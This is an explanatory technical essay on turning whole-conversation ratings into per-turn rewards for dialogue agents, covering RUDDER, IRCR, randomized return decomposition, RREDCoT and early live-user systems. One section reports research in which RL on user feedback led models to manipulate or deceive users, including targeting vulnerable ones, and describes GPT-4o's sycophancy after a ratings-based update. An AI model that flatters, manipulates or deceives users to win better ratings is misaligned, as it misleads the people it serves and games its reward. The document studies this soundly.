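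Psychology offers an alternative to both the sum and the average. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. The socialbot's ratings are compatible with this, since they hardly depended on length. The cab booking is also compatible. If the rating is the average of the worst turn and the last turn, 5, 5 and 1 give (1 + 1)/2 = 1. But the worst turn was also the last, so we can't separate their effects in this example. If the blunder had come first and the system had then recovered, the same rule would give (1 + 5)/2 = 3.

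There is fairly consistent evidence that endings matter. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) tested this with a regression. Crowdworkers rated a chatbot's individual replies and then the whole conversation, and the paper fitted

final rating = b_0 + b_1·q_1 + b_2·q_2 + … + b_T·q_T,

where q_t is the rating of turn t, averaged over three criteria. This is an additive model in which the weight depends on position. Later turns generally had larger weights, and the paper suggests that raters may remember recent turns better. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, likewise found that a successful suggestion in the final turn counted for more in the overall impression than success in the turns before it.

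Memory is only one explanation for the larger weights on late turns. A misunderstanding at turn 2 can spoil turns 5 and 6, and the regression will then assign most of the damage to the later turns because their ratings already reflect it. The last turn also often shows whether the user got what they came for. The larger weights therefore don't show that late replies caused more of the outcome, and a developer who simply gave those replies more reward could neglect the early mistake.

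The evidence on single bad turns is mixed. Siro and colleagues found that 96% of relevant turns belonged to dialogues that left a satisfactory overall impression, against 43% of irrelevant ones. An irrelevant reply is a strong but far from decisive sign of an unsatisfactory dialogue. The 43% figure would be hard to explain if people rated a conversation only by its worst turn. Other qualities can evidently compensate for an irrelevant reply, as Siro and colleagues also conclude.

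If ratings followed the peak-end rule, an additive model could only approximate them. Under that rule, improving a mediocre reply in the middle of a session would not change the rating, and repairing one of two equally bad replies would not help until the other was repaired too. An additive model would assign each kind of reply an average effect, which would be too small in some sessions and too large in others.

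### Who is rating

The relation between turn quality and session ratings may depend on who rates the session. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found that the average of turn-level judgments correlated reasonably well with third parties' dialogue ratings, but not with the users' own. The paper's explanation is that third parties could reread the conversation, while users might have forgotten parts of it. A developer who tests an additive method on annotators' session ratings may therefore get a more favourable result than users' ratings would give.

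*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) compared users' ratings with annotators' ratings on 1,131 Chinese dialogues. Fifty-one users asked their own questions, and people acting as a search system answered them. Right after each dialogue ended, the user rated each turn and then the whole dialogue from 0 to 4. Groups of three annotators later did the same from the transcripts.

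The annotators' initial agreement was no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.13 for both sessions and turns. Still, in more than 85% of cases at least two annotators gave the same grade and the third was at most one grade away. Much of the disagreement was between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied". With only two classes, satisfied or not, kappa rose to 0.17 for sessions and 0.28 for turns. Discussion raised agreement on sessions to 0.96, but the annotators' consensus may not match the user's experience.

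When all three annotators independently gave a session the same grade, the user's grade matched theirs in 62% of cases, or 91% if the top two grades are merged. When the annotators split two to one, the user disagreed with the majority in about a third of cases, even with those grades merged. Chu and colleagues therefore warn against discarding the minority view, as majority voting does.

Users also differ in how they rate replies. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 115 Chinese speakers plan meals, gifts, trips and courses of study with a language model and rate each of its replies from 1 to 5. When LLM judges tried to predict these ratings from the task, the conversation and the reply, with no information about the user, their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.21 with the users' ratings. A much cruder method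 reached 0.33. It copied the score that the same user had given to the most similar turn in a different kind of task, without judging the new reply.

The best method gave the judge a summary of the user's past ratings and requirements, then adjusted its scores to that user's usual range, and reached a correlation of 0.36. In a smaller test with 20 users, the summary alone raised the same judge's correlation from 0.14 to 0.30. All the judges in the main comparison ran on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and a stronger one might infer more from the reply itself. Wang and colleagues tested stronger models only with the summary included, and those reached correlations of up to 0.42. The users were mostly students and rated generously, with an average of 4.23.

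In additive decomposition, a rater's habits belong in the baseline, which becomes b_u for user u. Without this adjustment, if strict raters tend to ask about taxes and generous ones about recipes, the reward model will learn that replies about taxes are bad. Subtracting each user's average rating would help, but it requires several sessions per user. Wang and colleagues had about 16 sessions per user, whereas some 95% of the socialbot's conversations came from unique users. A baseline also cannot capture differences in taste. The reward itself depends on the user, since a short answer may please one person and disappoint another.

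### Rewards for pleasing the user

Even an exact decomposition would reward whatever raises the rating. Suppose the agent planning the vegetarian dinner compliments the man on his taste, and this lifts his rating from 4 to 4.5. A correct decomposition would give the compliment half a point of credit. Whole-session optimisation then encourages compliments, as it does anything else that raises the rating. Better credit assignment could even make flattery easier to learn, because it singles out the compliment, while broadcasting raises the target for every reply in the session. Conversations can also fail at their purpose and still be rated highly.

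In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this brought better feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly towards the rest, which an average rating would hardly reveal. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training on exploitable feedback can produce manipulation, but it does not measure how many real people would reward it.

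OpenAI had a milder form of this problem in a released product. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But these ratings apply to individual replies, so dividing a session rating more accurately among turns would not have prevented the failure.

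## General algorithms for redistributing a delayed reward

Dialogue researchers have divided session ratings using algorithms borrowed from work on video games and simulated robots, where the only reward may be a final score. RUDDER, IRCR and randomized return decomposition all turn that score into a reward for every step, but divide it differently.

We can apply all three to one invented session. A woman asks an agent why her home internet drops out every evening. The agent first asks whether it happens on all her devices. In its second reply, it tells her to restart the router, which she has already said she tried. In its third, it works out that her neighbours' networks use the same radio channel and explains how to switch to another. In its fourth, it responds to her thanks. She rates the conversation 8 out of 10.

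### RUDDER

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) rewards each step according to how much that step changes a prediction of the final outcome.

1. Collect complete sessions with their ratings.
2. Train a network to predict the final rating after each reply, from the conversation up to that point. Call the prediction after reply t g_t, and set g_0 to 0.
3. Give reply t the reward g_t − g_{t−1}.
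4. Add R − g_T at the end, so that the rewards sum to the actual rating.
5. Train the policy on these rewards, collect new sessions with it, and return to step 2.

For the session about the router, the network might produce these numbers:

| | Asks about devices | Suggests restart | Finds the channel | Answers thanks | End correction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, g_t | 6.5 | 5 | 7 | 7.5 | | |
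| Reward | 6.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |

If the network would have predicted 6 from the woman's opening message alone, the question about her devices earned only 0.5 of its 6.5 points. Any other opening reply would also have received the remaining 6 points, so those points don't affect which reply the agent chooses.

The network has to detect the useful reply when it occurs. If it predicted the rating only from the finished session, it could rely on the woman's thanks and ignore the reply that prompted them. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. They address it by having the network make predictions throughout the episode and giving it the differences between successive states as input. In their example, an agent picks up a key that it needs for a door. Every later state shows that the agent has the key, but only one difference shows it picking the key up,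 so the network has to store that event. In a conversation, the difference between successive states is the latest exchange.

They use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. Successive predictions draw on the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar and to cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other. If a network instead evaluated each stage separately, and its predictions had independent errors of 0.5 points, their differences would have errors of about 0.7 points, which is more than the reward assigned to the question about devices.

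### Why the next reward can be enough

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if the expected future reward is zero after every step:

E[r_{t+1} + … + r_T + (R − g_T) | s_t, a_t] = 0.

RUDDER meets this condition if its predictions are exact, meaning that g_t equals Q_t, the expected final rating after reply t. The rewards still to come are then

(Q_{t+1} − Q_t) + (Q_{t+2} − Q_{t+1}) + … + (R − Q_T) = R − Q_t.

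By definition, Q_t is the average of R after this reply, so the whole expression averages zero. The reply's own reward therefore includes everything the reply is expected to cause later.

This makes it valid to optimise one turn at a time. The reward for reply t is Q_t − Q_{t−1}, and Q_{t−1} is already fixed when the agent chooses the reply, so the reply with the highest reward also has the highest expected rating. The woman's thanks for the third reply raised the reward of the fourth, but this does no harm because they would have raised the reward of any fourth reply. In the rail-pass example, the opening question would receive 5, the opening advice 3, and both later replies 0, so an agent that maximised only the next reward would learn to open with the question.

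The condition holds only for the policy that produced the sessions, so the network must relearn the expected ratings as the agent improves. Its predictions also have to be accurate. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that even a poor redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged as long as it preserves the total reward, but this guarantee applies only to an agent that optimises the whole session.

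### RUDDER's results in games

In one of the artificial tasks in *RUDDER*, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. The right pair of moves loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately. With a delay of 6 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,000 episodes to reach 90% of the best expected return, while the fastest competitor, a form of potential-based shaping, needed about 4,000. With a delay of 20, RUDDER needed about 1,100 and the competitor needed 36,000. Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed the task to expose the weaknesses of shaping, so the size of RUDDER's lead is weak evidence of how the methods compare on other problems.

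The main test compared PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games after 200 million frames of play. Final scores were higher with RUDDER in 29 games and higher without it in 23. The researchers then selected four games with long delays, the first four in this table. RUDDER raised scores considerably in all four, but it lowered them severely in some other games.

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
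|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |

In Seaquest, RUDDER rewarded surfacing to refill oxygen, which earns no points. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute most of RUDDER's failures to the LSTM, citing spurious rewards in Hero and explaining away in Double Dunk as examples. As a safeguard, they trained PPO on a weighted mixture of the original and redistributed rewards. The weight of the redistributed rewards fell to zero when the error in the network's final prediction reached a fifth of the largest return seen so far.

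### IRCR

*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) introduces Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR), an algorithm that gives every step the outcome of its whole episode and averages across episodes to separate good steps from bad ones. It does not use a prediction network.

1. Rescale the session's rating to lie between 0 and 1, using (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min), where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ratings so far.
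2. Give this number to every turn of the session.
3. If the same reply in the same situation occurs in several sessions, average its numbers.
4. Train the policy on the averages, collect new sessions, and repeat.

Suppose the agent has had four sessions, rated 8, 6, 2 and 10. The rescaled ratings are 0.75, 0.5, 0 and 1, so every turn of the router session starts with 0.75. If the question about devices also occurred in the session rated 6, its average is 0.625. If the advice to restart also occurred in the session rated 2, its average is 0.375, and if the advice about the channel also occurred in the session rated 10, its average is 0.875. The reply to the thanks occurred in all four sessions, so its average is 0.5625.

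Averaging usually understates the differences between steps because each step gets some of the credit or blame for its neighbours. When the two-turn sessions AB, AC and BC were rated 6, 4 and 4, the additive solution was 3 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. Averaging the ratings of the sessions that contain each turn gives 5 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C. The ranking is correct, but C trails by 1 point instead of 2. A small example by Gangwani and colleagues has two successive choices, with a return of 3 if both are right and 1 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, averaging gives each right choice 2 and each wrong one 1. The rewards for the best combination then add up to 4, although its return is 3.

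The averages also depend on how the agent behaved when it collected the data. If the best combination is seven times as common as each of the others, the right choices get 2.75 instead of 2. Gangwani and colleagues warn that an agent stuck in one region of a task may produce deceptive rewards that keep it there.

If no turn ever recurs, there is nothing to average, and all four replies about the router keep their 0.75. IRCR then amounts to broadcasting a rescaled rating. The version for robots does this by storing the whole episode's return with each step, and the network that estimates long-term value has to generalise from similar steps. Adding up broadcast ratings creates an incentive to prolong sessions, but this probably did little harm in locomotion tasks, where an episode ends early if the robot falls over.

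Gangwani and colleagues tested IRCR on simulated robots learning to move. They withheld all rewards until the last step and then gave the robot the total. TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, scored 235 on a one-legged hopper when it learned from this total alone and 2,981 with IRCR. Its scores on Half-Cheetah, a running robot, were −123 and 6,844. In a separate task, a robot arm had to put a peg in a hole. Soft Actor-Critic, another standard algorithm, scored 104 without IRCR and 160 with it, while random movement scored 90.

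These baselines learned almost nothing, so beating them required only some usable signal at each step. The comparison with reward regression is more informative because that method uses a Transformer to divide the return among the steps. IRCR learned faster on every task for which the researchers had regression results, but they had none for three tasks. The researchers suggest that training the Transformer may have been unstable.

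### Randomized return decomposition

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) return to additive decomposition in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*. Adding up the rewards of every step takes a lot of computation when an episode has 1,000 steps, so their algorithm estimates the sum from a random sample of steps.

1. Pick K of the session's T turns at random, with every turn equally likely.
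2. Let the reward model score these K turns, add the scores, and multiply by T/K.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the rating.
4. Repeat with other sessions and other random picks, then train the policy on the model's turn rewards.

If I is the random set of turns, the estimate of the total is

R̂ = (T/K) Σ_{t in I} r(s_t, a_t).

Each turn has a probability of K/T of being in I, so the expected value of the estimate is

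E[R̂] = (T/K) Σ_t (K/T) r(s_t, a_t) = Σ_t r(s_t, a_t).

On average the estimate is therefore the full sum, but its random variation adds to the squared error:

E[(R − R̂)²] = (R − Σ_t r_t)² + Var(R̂).

The first term is the ordinary least-squares loss. The second is

Var(R̂) = T² · Var(r) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)),

where Var(r) is the variance of the turn rewards within the session.

Suppose the reward model gives the four replies about the router 2, 0, 5 and 1. These add up to 8, so the ordinary loss is zero. With K = 2, the algorithm might pick the first two replies and estimate the total as 2 × (2 + 0) = 4, or pick the first and third and get 14. The six possible pairs give 4, 14, 6, 10, 2 and 12. These estimates average 8, but their mean squared distance from 8 is 18.7, so the model incurs this loss even though its total is right.

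| Turns sampled, K | Loss for 2, 0, 5, 1 | Loss for 2, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 0 |
| 2 | 18.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The extra term penalizes uneven rewards and shrinks as K grows. It disappears when K = T, leaving ordinary additive decomposition. Ren and colleagues show that when K = 1 and sessions are equally long, the best reward for a turn is the average of R/T over the sessions in which it occurs. Apart from scale, this is the uniform redistribution used in IRCR. For A, B and C, setting K = 1 gives rewards of 2.5, 2.5 and 2, compared with 3, 3 and 1 when K = 2.

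The penalty also resolves the ambiguity left by least squares. If no turn recurs and the model can fit every turn separately, an equal split is the only solution with zero loss for any K below T. Any differences in reward between the replies about the router would then have to come from how the model generalises. For example, if a network gives every suggestion to restart the router the same reward, it cannot match the equal shares from sessions with different ratings, so its prediction is a compromise between them.

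### Results on robots and games

Ren and colleagues used the same kind of robot tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, K = 64 and 30 training runs per method. In their learning curves, randomized return decomposition generally learned faster and ended higher than IRCR, RUDDER and two other methods. It also did best on three of four Atari games, while IRCR did best on the fourth, RoadRunner.

Ren and colleagues also ran a version that subtracts the variance penalty. It did worse in most of the robot tasks, so favouring equal rewards evidently helped. But relatively large values of K worked better than small ones. Raising K from 64 to 128 visibly improved results only in Half-Cheetah, whose episodes never end early. The best setting seems to combine a good fit to the total with a mild preference for even rewards, although they could find it by trying six values in a simulator.

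They also checked the learned rewards. The robots' true task was to run in one direction, and the learned reward for a step correlated strongly with the distance covered in that step. Few dialogue datasets allow a comparable check, because nobody knows the true reward for a reply.

### RREDCoT

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The usual training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to one question and gives every token in an answer the same credit. RREDCoT instead divides the credit among segments of the reasoning and uses the language model itself in place of RUDDER's LSTM.

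1. Let the model write its reasoning and answer.
2. Cut the reasoning at line breaks and similar markers, then merge neighbouring segments where the model was least uncertain about what to write.
3. After each segment, compute the probability that the model assigns to a known correct answer, and to a written reference solution.
4. Weight each segment by the change in these two probabilities, and rescale the weights.

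A segment that makes the correct answer more likely therefore gets more credit, just as the advice about the radio channel got credit for raising the predicted rating. Ielanskyi and colleagues note that the weights must sum to 1 to preserve the total reward. In their main experiment, however, they divide by the sum of the absolute values, so the weights sum to 1 only if none is negative.

They trained a model with 4 billion parameters and measured its accuracy on mathematics problems:

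| Test | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH500 | 80.4% | 82.3% |

The gains are small: an AIME set has 30 problems, and even the largest gain is less than two problems. The two runs also seem to have used different rewards for the final answer, so it is hard to attribute the gains to redistribution alone. RREDCoT also took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation.

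The credit RREDCoT assigned agreed fairly well with a more direct method, especially late in the reasoning. The direct method stops the model at the end of a segment, has it finish from there many times, and counts how often it gets the right answer. This took 100 GPU-hours for 30 questions with up to 40 segments each, which is why Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for a method that needs less compute.

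The shortcut needs a correct answer and some idea of the steps towards it, and an open conversation has neither. A chain of thought also has no user, so all the randomness comes from the model. In a dialogue, the user's next message can change the expected rating for reasons unrelated to the agent's reply. For dialogue, a developer would have to replace the probability of the answer with a predicted rating, and would then face RUDDER's original problem of learning to predict it.

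*RED* (2024) redistributes feedback on a complete answer to its individual tokens. It reports consistent improvements in question answering and summarisation over PPO with one reward at the end of the answer. One of its measures was a reward model's score, which can rise without people liking the answers more. *RED* starts from feedback on a single answer, so it does not divide a rating among turns.

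### When people give the ratings

In the robot tasks, the return is the sum of the simulator's per-step rewards, so additive decomposition is correct by construction. The same steps also always produce the same return. A person's rating is not a sum of known parts, and it varies with taste and mood.

IRCR copies this noise undiluted to every turn if no turn recurs across sessions, while randomized return decomposition spreads it over the session and relies on the reward model to average it out. RUDDER's network also averages over many sessions, but its end correction adds the unexplained part of each rating back to the session, normally as a bonus or penalty after the last reply. A developer could omit this correction, since it would average zero if the network's predictions were right on average.

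The predictions are unlikely to be precise. Bodigutla and colleagues (2020) achieved a correlation of 0.70. Even that would leave a typical error of 1.4 × √(1 − 0.70²), or about 1 point out of 5, on ratings with the socialbot's standard deviation of 1.4. In the Atari games, an error of that relative size, a fifth of the maximum, would have triggered RUDDER's safeguard, and the redistributed rewards would not have been used.

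Rated sessions are also scarce. Gangwani and colleagues used IRCR to teach an agent to cross a grid of only 2,500 squares, and this took 15,000 episodes. At the rate the Alexa socialbot collected ratings, 15,000 would take about six weeks. Conversations also hardly ever recur, unlike squares on a grid. Robots rarely repeat a position exactly either, but a small change in a joint's angle usually has a small effect, so a network can generalise from nearby positions. Generalising is harder in conversation, where a single "not" can turn good advice into bad.

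All three algorithms also repeatedly collect new episodes with the updated policy, which is easy in a simulator. The returns from the new behaviour can correct a mistaken reward before the agent has trained on it for long. A developer who trains on a fixed set of conversations gets no such correction. Collecting new dialogues requires more users in every round, and the developer cannot take the woman back to the second reply, have the agent skip the advice to restart, and see whether she now gives a 9.

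## Early systems tested with live users

Dialogue researchers were turning session outcomes into turn rewards several years before RUDDER. Three systems that did this were also tested with live users: a restaurant guide built at Cambridge (2015), the Alexa socialbot MILABOT (2017) and Chai Research's chatbots (2023). Only MILABOT learned from users' ratings of whole sessions. The restaurant guide's turn rewards came from scores computed by a program, and Chai Research relied mostly on whether users kept talking.

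### Rated telephone calls

The Cambridge work built on an earlier project that collected ratings of calls but did not test a trained agent live. *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2012) studied a telephone line on which customers with a faulty landline made an appointment with a technician. A call passed through up to eight stages, and at each one the system chose only whether to speak in a neutral, calm or dynamic tone. Callers filled in a questionnaire after each of 740 calls, and the researchers put each overall rating on a scale from −1 to 1.

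They tried two ways of dividing the rating. One was additive decomposition, which gave each move from one stage to another its own reward. This had the same ambiguity as the greeting and the farewell. Stage 5 always led back to stage 3, so two of the moves always occurred together and their separate rewards could not be determined from the ratings. A penalty on large rewards, as in regularised least squares, resolved the ambiguity.

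The other method first estimates V, the average score of calls that pass through a stage, and then rewards each move by the change in V:

r_t = γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

The opening also receives the starting value, V(s_1). Calls might, for example, average a rating of 0.1 at the start, 0.3 once the caller has named a date and 0.7 once the system has booked an appointment. Without the discount, the rewards are then 0.1 for starting, 0.2 for getting the date and 0.4 for the booking, which add up to 0.7. This is RUDDER with a table of averages in place of the network, but without the correction at the end, so the rewards still add up to 0.7 if the system books the wrong day and the caller gives a −1.

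Some callers in the data accepted an appointment other than the one they had planned and gave a poor rating, and both methods scored these calls far too high. Both also gave the wrong score to every call in which the user hung up, until El Asri and colleagues added hanging up as a separate stage. On 200 calls held out from training, the totals differed from the ratings by about 0.3 on average, on a scale 2 points wide.

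In *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013) went on to train agents, but with a simulated user looking for a restaurant. A formula scored each dialogue by its length and by how many search criteria the system got right, got wrong or left empty. One agent learned from 600 dialogues with the score spread over the turns, and another learned from the same dialogues with the score given at the end. In 200 new dialogues, their average scores were 0.13 and 0.007 respectively. The difference has a 95% margin of about 0.13, so the interval just includes zero. Still, the first agent confirmed all three criteria and took 11.6 turns, while the second confirmed 0.8 of them on average and took 8.6 turns.

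### Cambridge restaurant search

Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, built a spoken guide to about 150 restaurants in Cambridge. It did not write its own sentences. At each turn the policy picked one of 20 actions, such as asking for the price range or confirming the area, and a template supplied the words. The agent lost 1 point per turn and gained 20 at the end if it had completed the task, so a dialogue of N turns had the return

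R = 20 × (1 if successful, otherwise 0) − N.

An agent that starts from random behaviour needs many dialogues to learn what leads to the 20 points, and every bad dialogue is a problem when the users are real. The researchers therefore wanted to give rewards earlier in the dialogue. They rejected El Asri and colleagues' approach, arguing that it changes the objective, whereas potential-based shaping does not. But El Asri and colleagues had claimed in 2013 that their rewards left the best policy unchanged.

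Who is right depends on the version. The 2012 and 2013 rewards add up to the average score for the final stage. They preserve the objective if that stage contains everything that affects the rating, but the wrongly booked appointments show that it did not. Su and colleagues cite the 2014 version, *Task Completion Transfer Learning for Reward Inference* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin), which tries to fix this. It estimates the expected total after each action twice, once knowing whether the task succeeded and once without knowing, and adds the difference to the reward at every turn. Each difference corrects for the whole rest of the dialogue, so a ten-turn dialogue contains ten overlapping corrections. These do not cancel as the terms in potential-based reward shaping do, and they can change which policy is best.

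Su and colleagues also describe the earlier method as spreading expert ratings. El Asri and colleagues had designed it for experts, but callers rated the 740 calls, and in the 2014 paper a formula scored 1,500 simulated dialogues. The correction slightly raised the rank correlation between the totals and the formula's scores, from 0.85 to as much as 0.87. No agent trained this way was tested with live users.

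The Cambridge rule has three steps:

1. Generate dialogues with a simulated user and compute the return of each.
2. Train a recurrent network that outputs one number per turn, so that the numbers add up to the return. The loss is (R − Σ_t r_t)², as in additive decomposition.
3. Use each output as the potential Φ, and give the agent the change in Φ in addition to its ordinary reward.

The third step is odd because the network learns shares of the return, but the agent then receives the differences between successive shares. For example, a successful five-turn dialogue has a return of 15, and we can suppose the potential is zero before the first turn.

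| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Extra reward if Φ is the output | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Extra reward if Φ is the running total | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The fourth turn contributed 4 points to the return, but its extra reward was −1 because the third contributed 5. Using the running total as the potential would have made each turn's extra reward equal to its contribution. The outputs may still have roughly indicated how the dialogue was going, since the network's input included the system's current estimates of what the user wanted, and its outputs could rise once these were clear. Su and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis.

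Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged only if the potential has a fixed value at the end of every dialogue, and the paper does not say whether it did. If it did not, the agent also received a small bonus for ending a dialogue on a turn with a high output.

The researchers trained the network on 18,000 simulated dialogues, and again on 1,000. The version with gated recurrent units (GRUs) predicted returns about as well when trained on the smaller set. The researchers took this as a sign that people could annotate enough dialogues to replace the simulator, but they did not try it. All the training targets were computed task returns.

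Each agent trained with a simulated user and was tested after every 50 of its first 1,000 training dialogues, with results averaged over ten policies. The agent with the GRU's rewards learned fastest, followed by one with a hand-written shaping reward, which required knowing the user's task, and then one with no shaping.

For the live run, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and trained three policies with the extra rewards and three without. The policies started from random behaviour and learned over 400 dialogues. Those with the extra rewards improved faster early in training. The results are learning curves of task return, smoothed over 100 dialogues at a time. The researchers did not have people compare the finished policies with learning turned off, so the run is evidence of faster learning but not of a better final agent.

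In a companion paper, *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) explain why they avoided users' ratings. They cite earlier work in which the ratings were so noisy that agents learned slowly and ended up with poor policies, and they doubt that real users would bother to give any. Success was also hard to compute, because paid users failed to follow their assigned task in at least 20% of dialogues. The system could then do everything a user asked and still be scored as a failure. Researchers usually dealt with this by discarding every dialogue in which the computed result and the user's judgment disagreed.

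In this second paper, a network estimated success at the end of each dialogue without being given the task, and the agent received only that final reward. It learned from 500 dialogues, while an agent trained in the usual way needed about 850 to obtain 500 usable ones. People then rated 600 dialogues with the finished policies. The new agent averaged 3.94 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.77, and users called 89.5% of its dialogues successful, against 84.9%. Both differences are about one and a half standard errors, so the two agents can fairly be considered equally good. The Cambridge group did not run a similar test with people on final policies trained with the reward spread over the turns.

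In a later experiment, the reward did come from human judgments. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, trained a network on 400 telephone dialogues about bus times, in which annotators had scored interaction quality at every turn. The network's score from 1 to 5 then replaced the 20 points for success. With simulated users asking about buses under six constraints, the agent completed 97% of tasks, compared with 81% under the ordinary reward. The network's scores transferred poorly to dialogues about Cambridge restaurants, where the agent completed only 44% of tasks, compared with 99% under the ordinary reward.

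### MILABOT

MILABOT was a Montreal team's entry in the 2017 Alexa Prize. Many small programs proposed replies, and a neural network scored them and chose one. Amazon asked users to rate each conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. The team had 4,340 rated conversations and wanted a reward for every reply.

It used broadcasting. A linear model, g, looks at a reply in its context and tries to predict the final rating, by minimising

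Σ over conversations Σ over turns (g(s_t, a_t) − R)².

Broadcasting the session rating to every reply turns a 15-reply conversation rated 4 into 15 training examples, each with a target of 4. A model trained on broadcast ratings estimates the expected final rating after a reply, not how much the reply contributed to it.

The loss also weights every turn equally, so a conversation with 60 replies influences the model ten times as much as one with six, although each has only one rating. The team set aside 1,085 conversations for testing, which left tens of thousands of training examples but only 3,255 independent outcomes.

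With so few ratings, the team restricted the model to 23 features. Fourteen of them describe the user's last message or the length of the conversation so far. In a linear model, these add the same amount to every proposed reply's score, so they cannot affect which reply scores highest. The other nine describe the reply: its length, whether it contains only filler words, and six numbers that mostly reflect how crowdworkers would probably rate it. Crowdworkers had earlier supplied almost 200,000 ratings of single replies. In choosing between replies, the users' session ratings could therefore do little more than adjust the weight given to those crowd judgments and the reply's length.

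The predictions were poor. Their mean squared error on the test conversations was 0.96, against 0.99 for always predicting the average, so the model explained about 3% of the variation in ratings. The rank correlation with the users' ratings was 0.19. The team blamed the shortage of data and the many other influences on a rating, including speech recognition errors, the user's mood and age, and the user's expectations of the socialbot. It also suspected that one misunderstanding at the end could ruin the rating of an otherwise excellent conversation.

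The team tested six policies between 29 July and 6 August 2017. Alexa assigned each user to one at random, and about 200 people rated each policy. Two policies learned from the predicted ratings. One started from the network trained on crowd ratings and adjusted it to match g. The other used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes each reply more probable in proportion to its reward, with g as the reward. A third policy also used REINFORCE but gave each of the T turns an equal share, R/T, of the real rating R. Both REINFORCE policies set the reward to zero when the user's next message was negative, which adds a local signal to the session rating. All three policies relied on single-turn optimisation.

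| Policy | Average rating, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Fixed preference for two of the programs | 2.86 ± 0.22 |
| Crowd ratings of single replies | 2.80 ± 0.21 |
| Crowd ratings, then predicted session ratings | 2.74 ± 0.21 |
| REINFORCE with equal shares | 2.86 ± 0.21 |
| REINFORCE with predicted session ratings | 2.84 ± 0.23 |
| Q-learning in a simulation, with crowd ratings | 3.15 ± 0.20 |

Predicted session ratings did not help. Adding them to the crowd ratings changed the average by −0.06, and using them instead of equal shares changed it by −0.02, each with a margin of error of about 0.3. The test could have missed an improvement of a quarter of a point, but the model explained so little that there is no particular reason to expect one.

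The winning policy used no session ratings. The team trained it with Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of an action, in a simulation that drew on recorded conversations. The simulation rewarded replies according to the crowd ratings, and the agent could learn from it that a risky reply sometimes leads to higher rewards later. The team reports that this policy did significantly better than every other policy, using a one-sided test. The comparison with the fixed preference, one of five, would have narrowly missed the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test.

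The advantage did not last. In a second test, with about 800 ratings, REINFORCE with equal shares scored 3.06 and Q-learning 2.92. In a third, with about 600, they scored 3.03 and 3.06 respectively. When the three tests are weighted by precision, Q-learning averages 0.01 points lower, with a margin of error of 0.13. The team concluded that both policies were substantially better than the rest, but this seems unfounded for REINFORCE with equal shares. It scored 2.86 in the only test that included the other policies, the same as the fixed preference. The team also warned against comparing scores between tests, because school holidays were ending and users were changing.

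Estimates from recorded conversations could not replace these tests. Before going live, the team estimated each policy's rating by reweighting old conversations towards the replies the policy would have chosen. The estimate for crowd ratings followed by predicted session ratings was 0.94, which is below the lowest possible rating, but users then rated that policy 2.74. REINFORCE with equal shares had a much higher estimate than Q-learning, at 2.45 against 2.08. The team had cautioned that the estimate was biased and that REINFORCE had been trained to maximise it.

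### Users who leave no score

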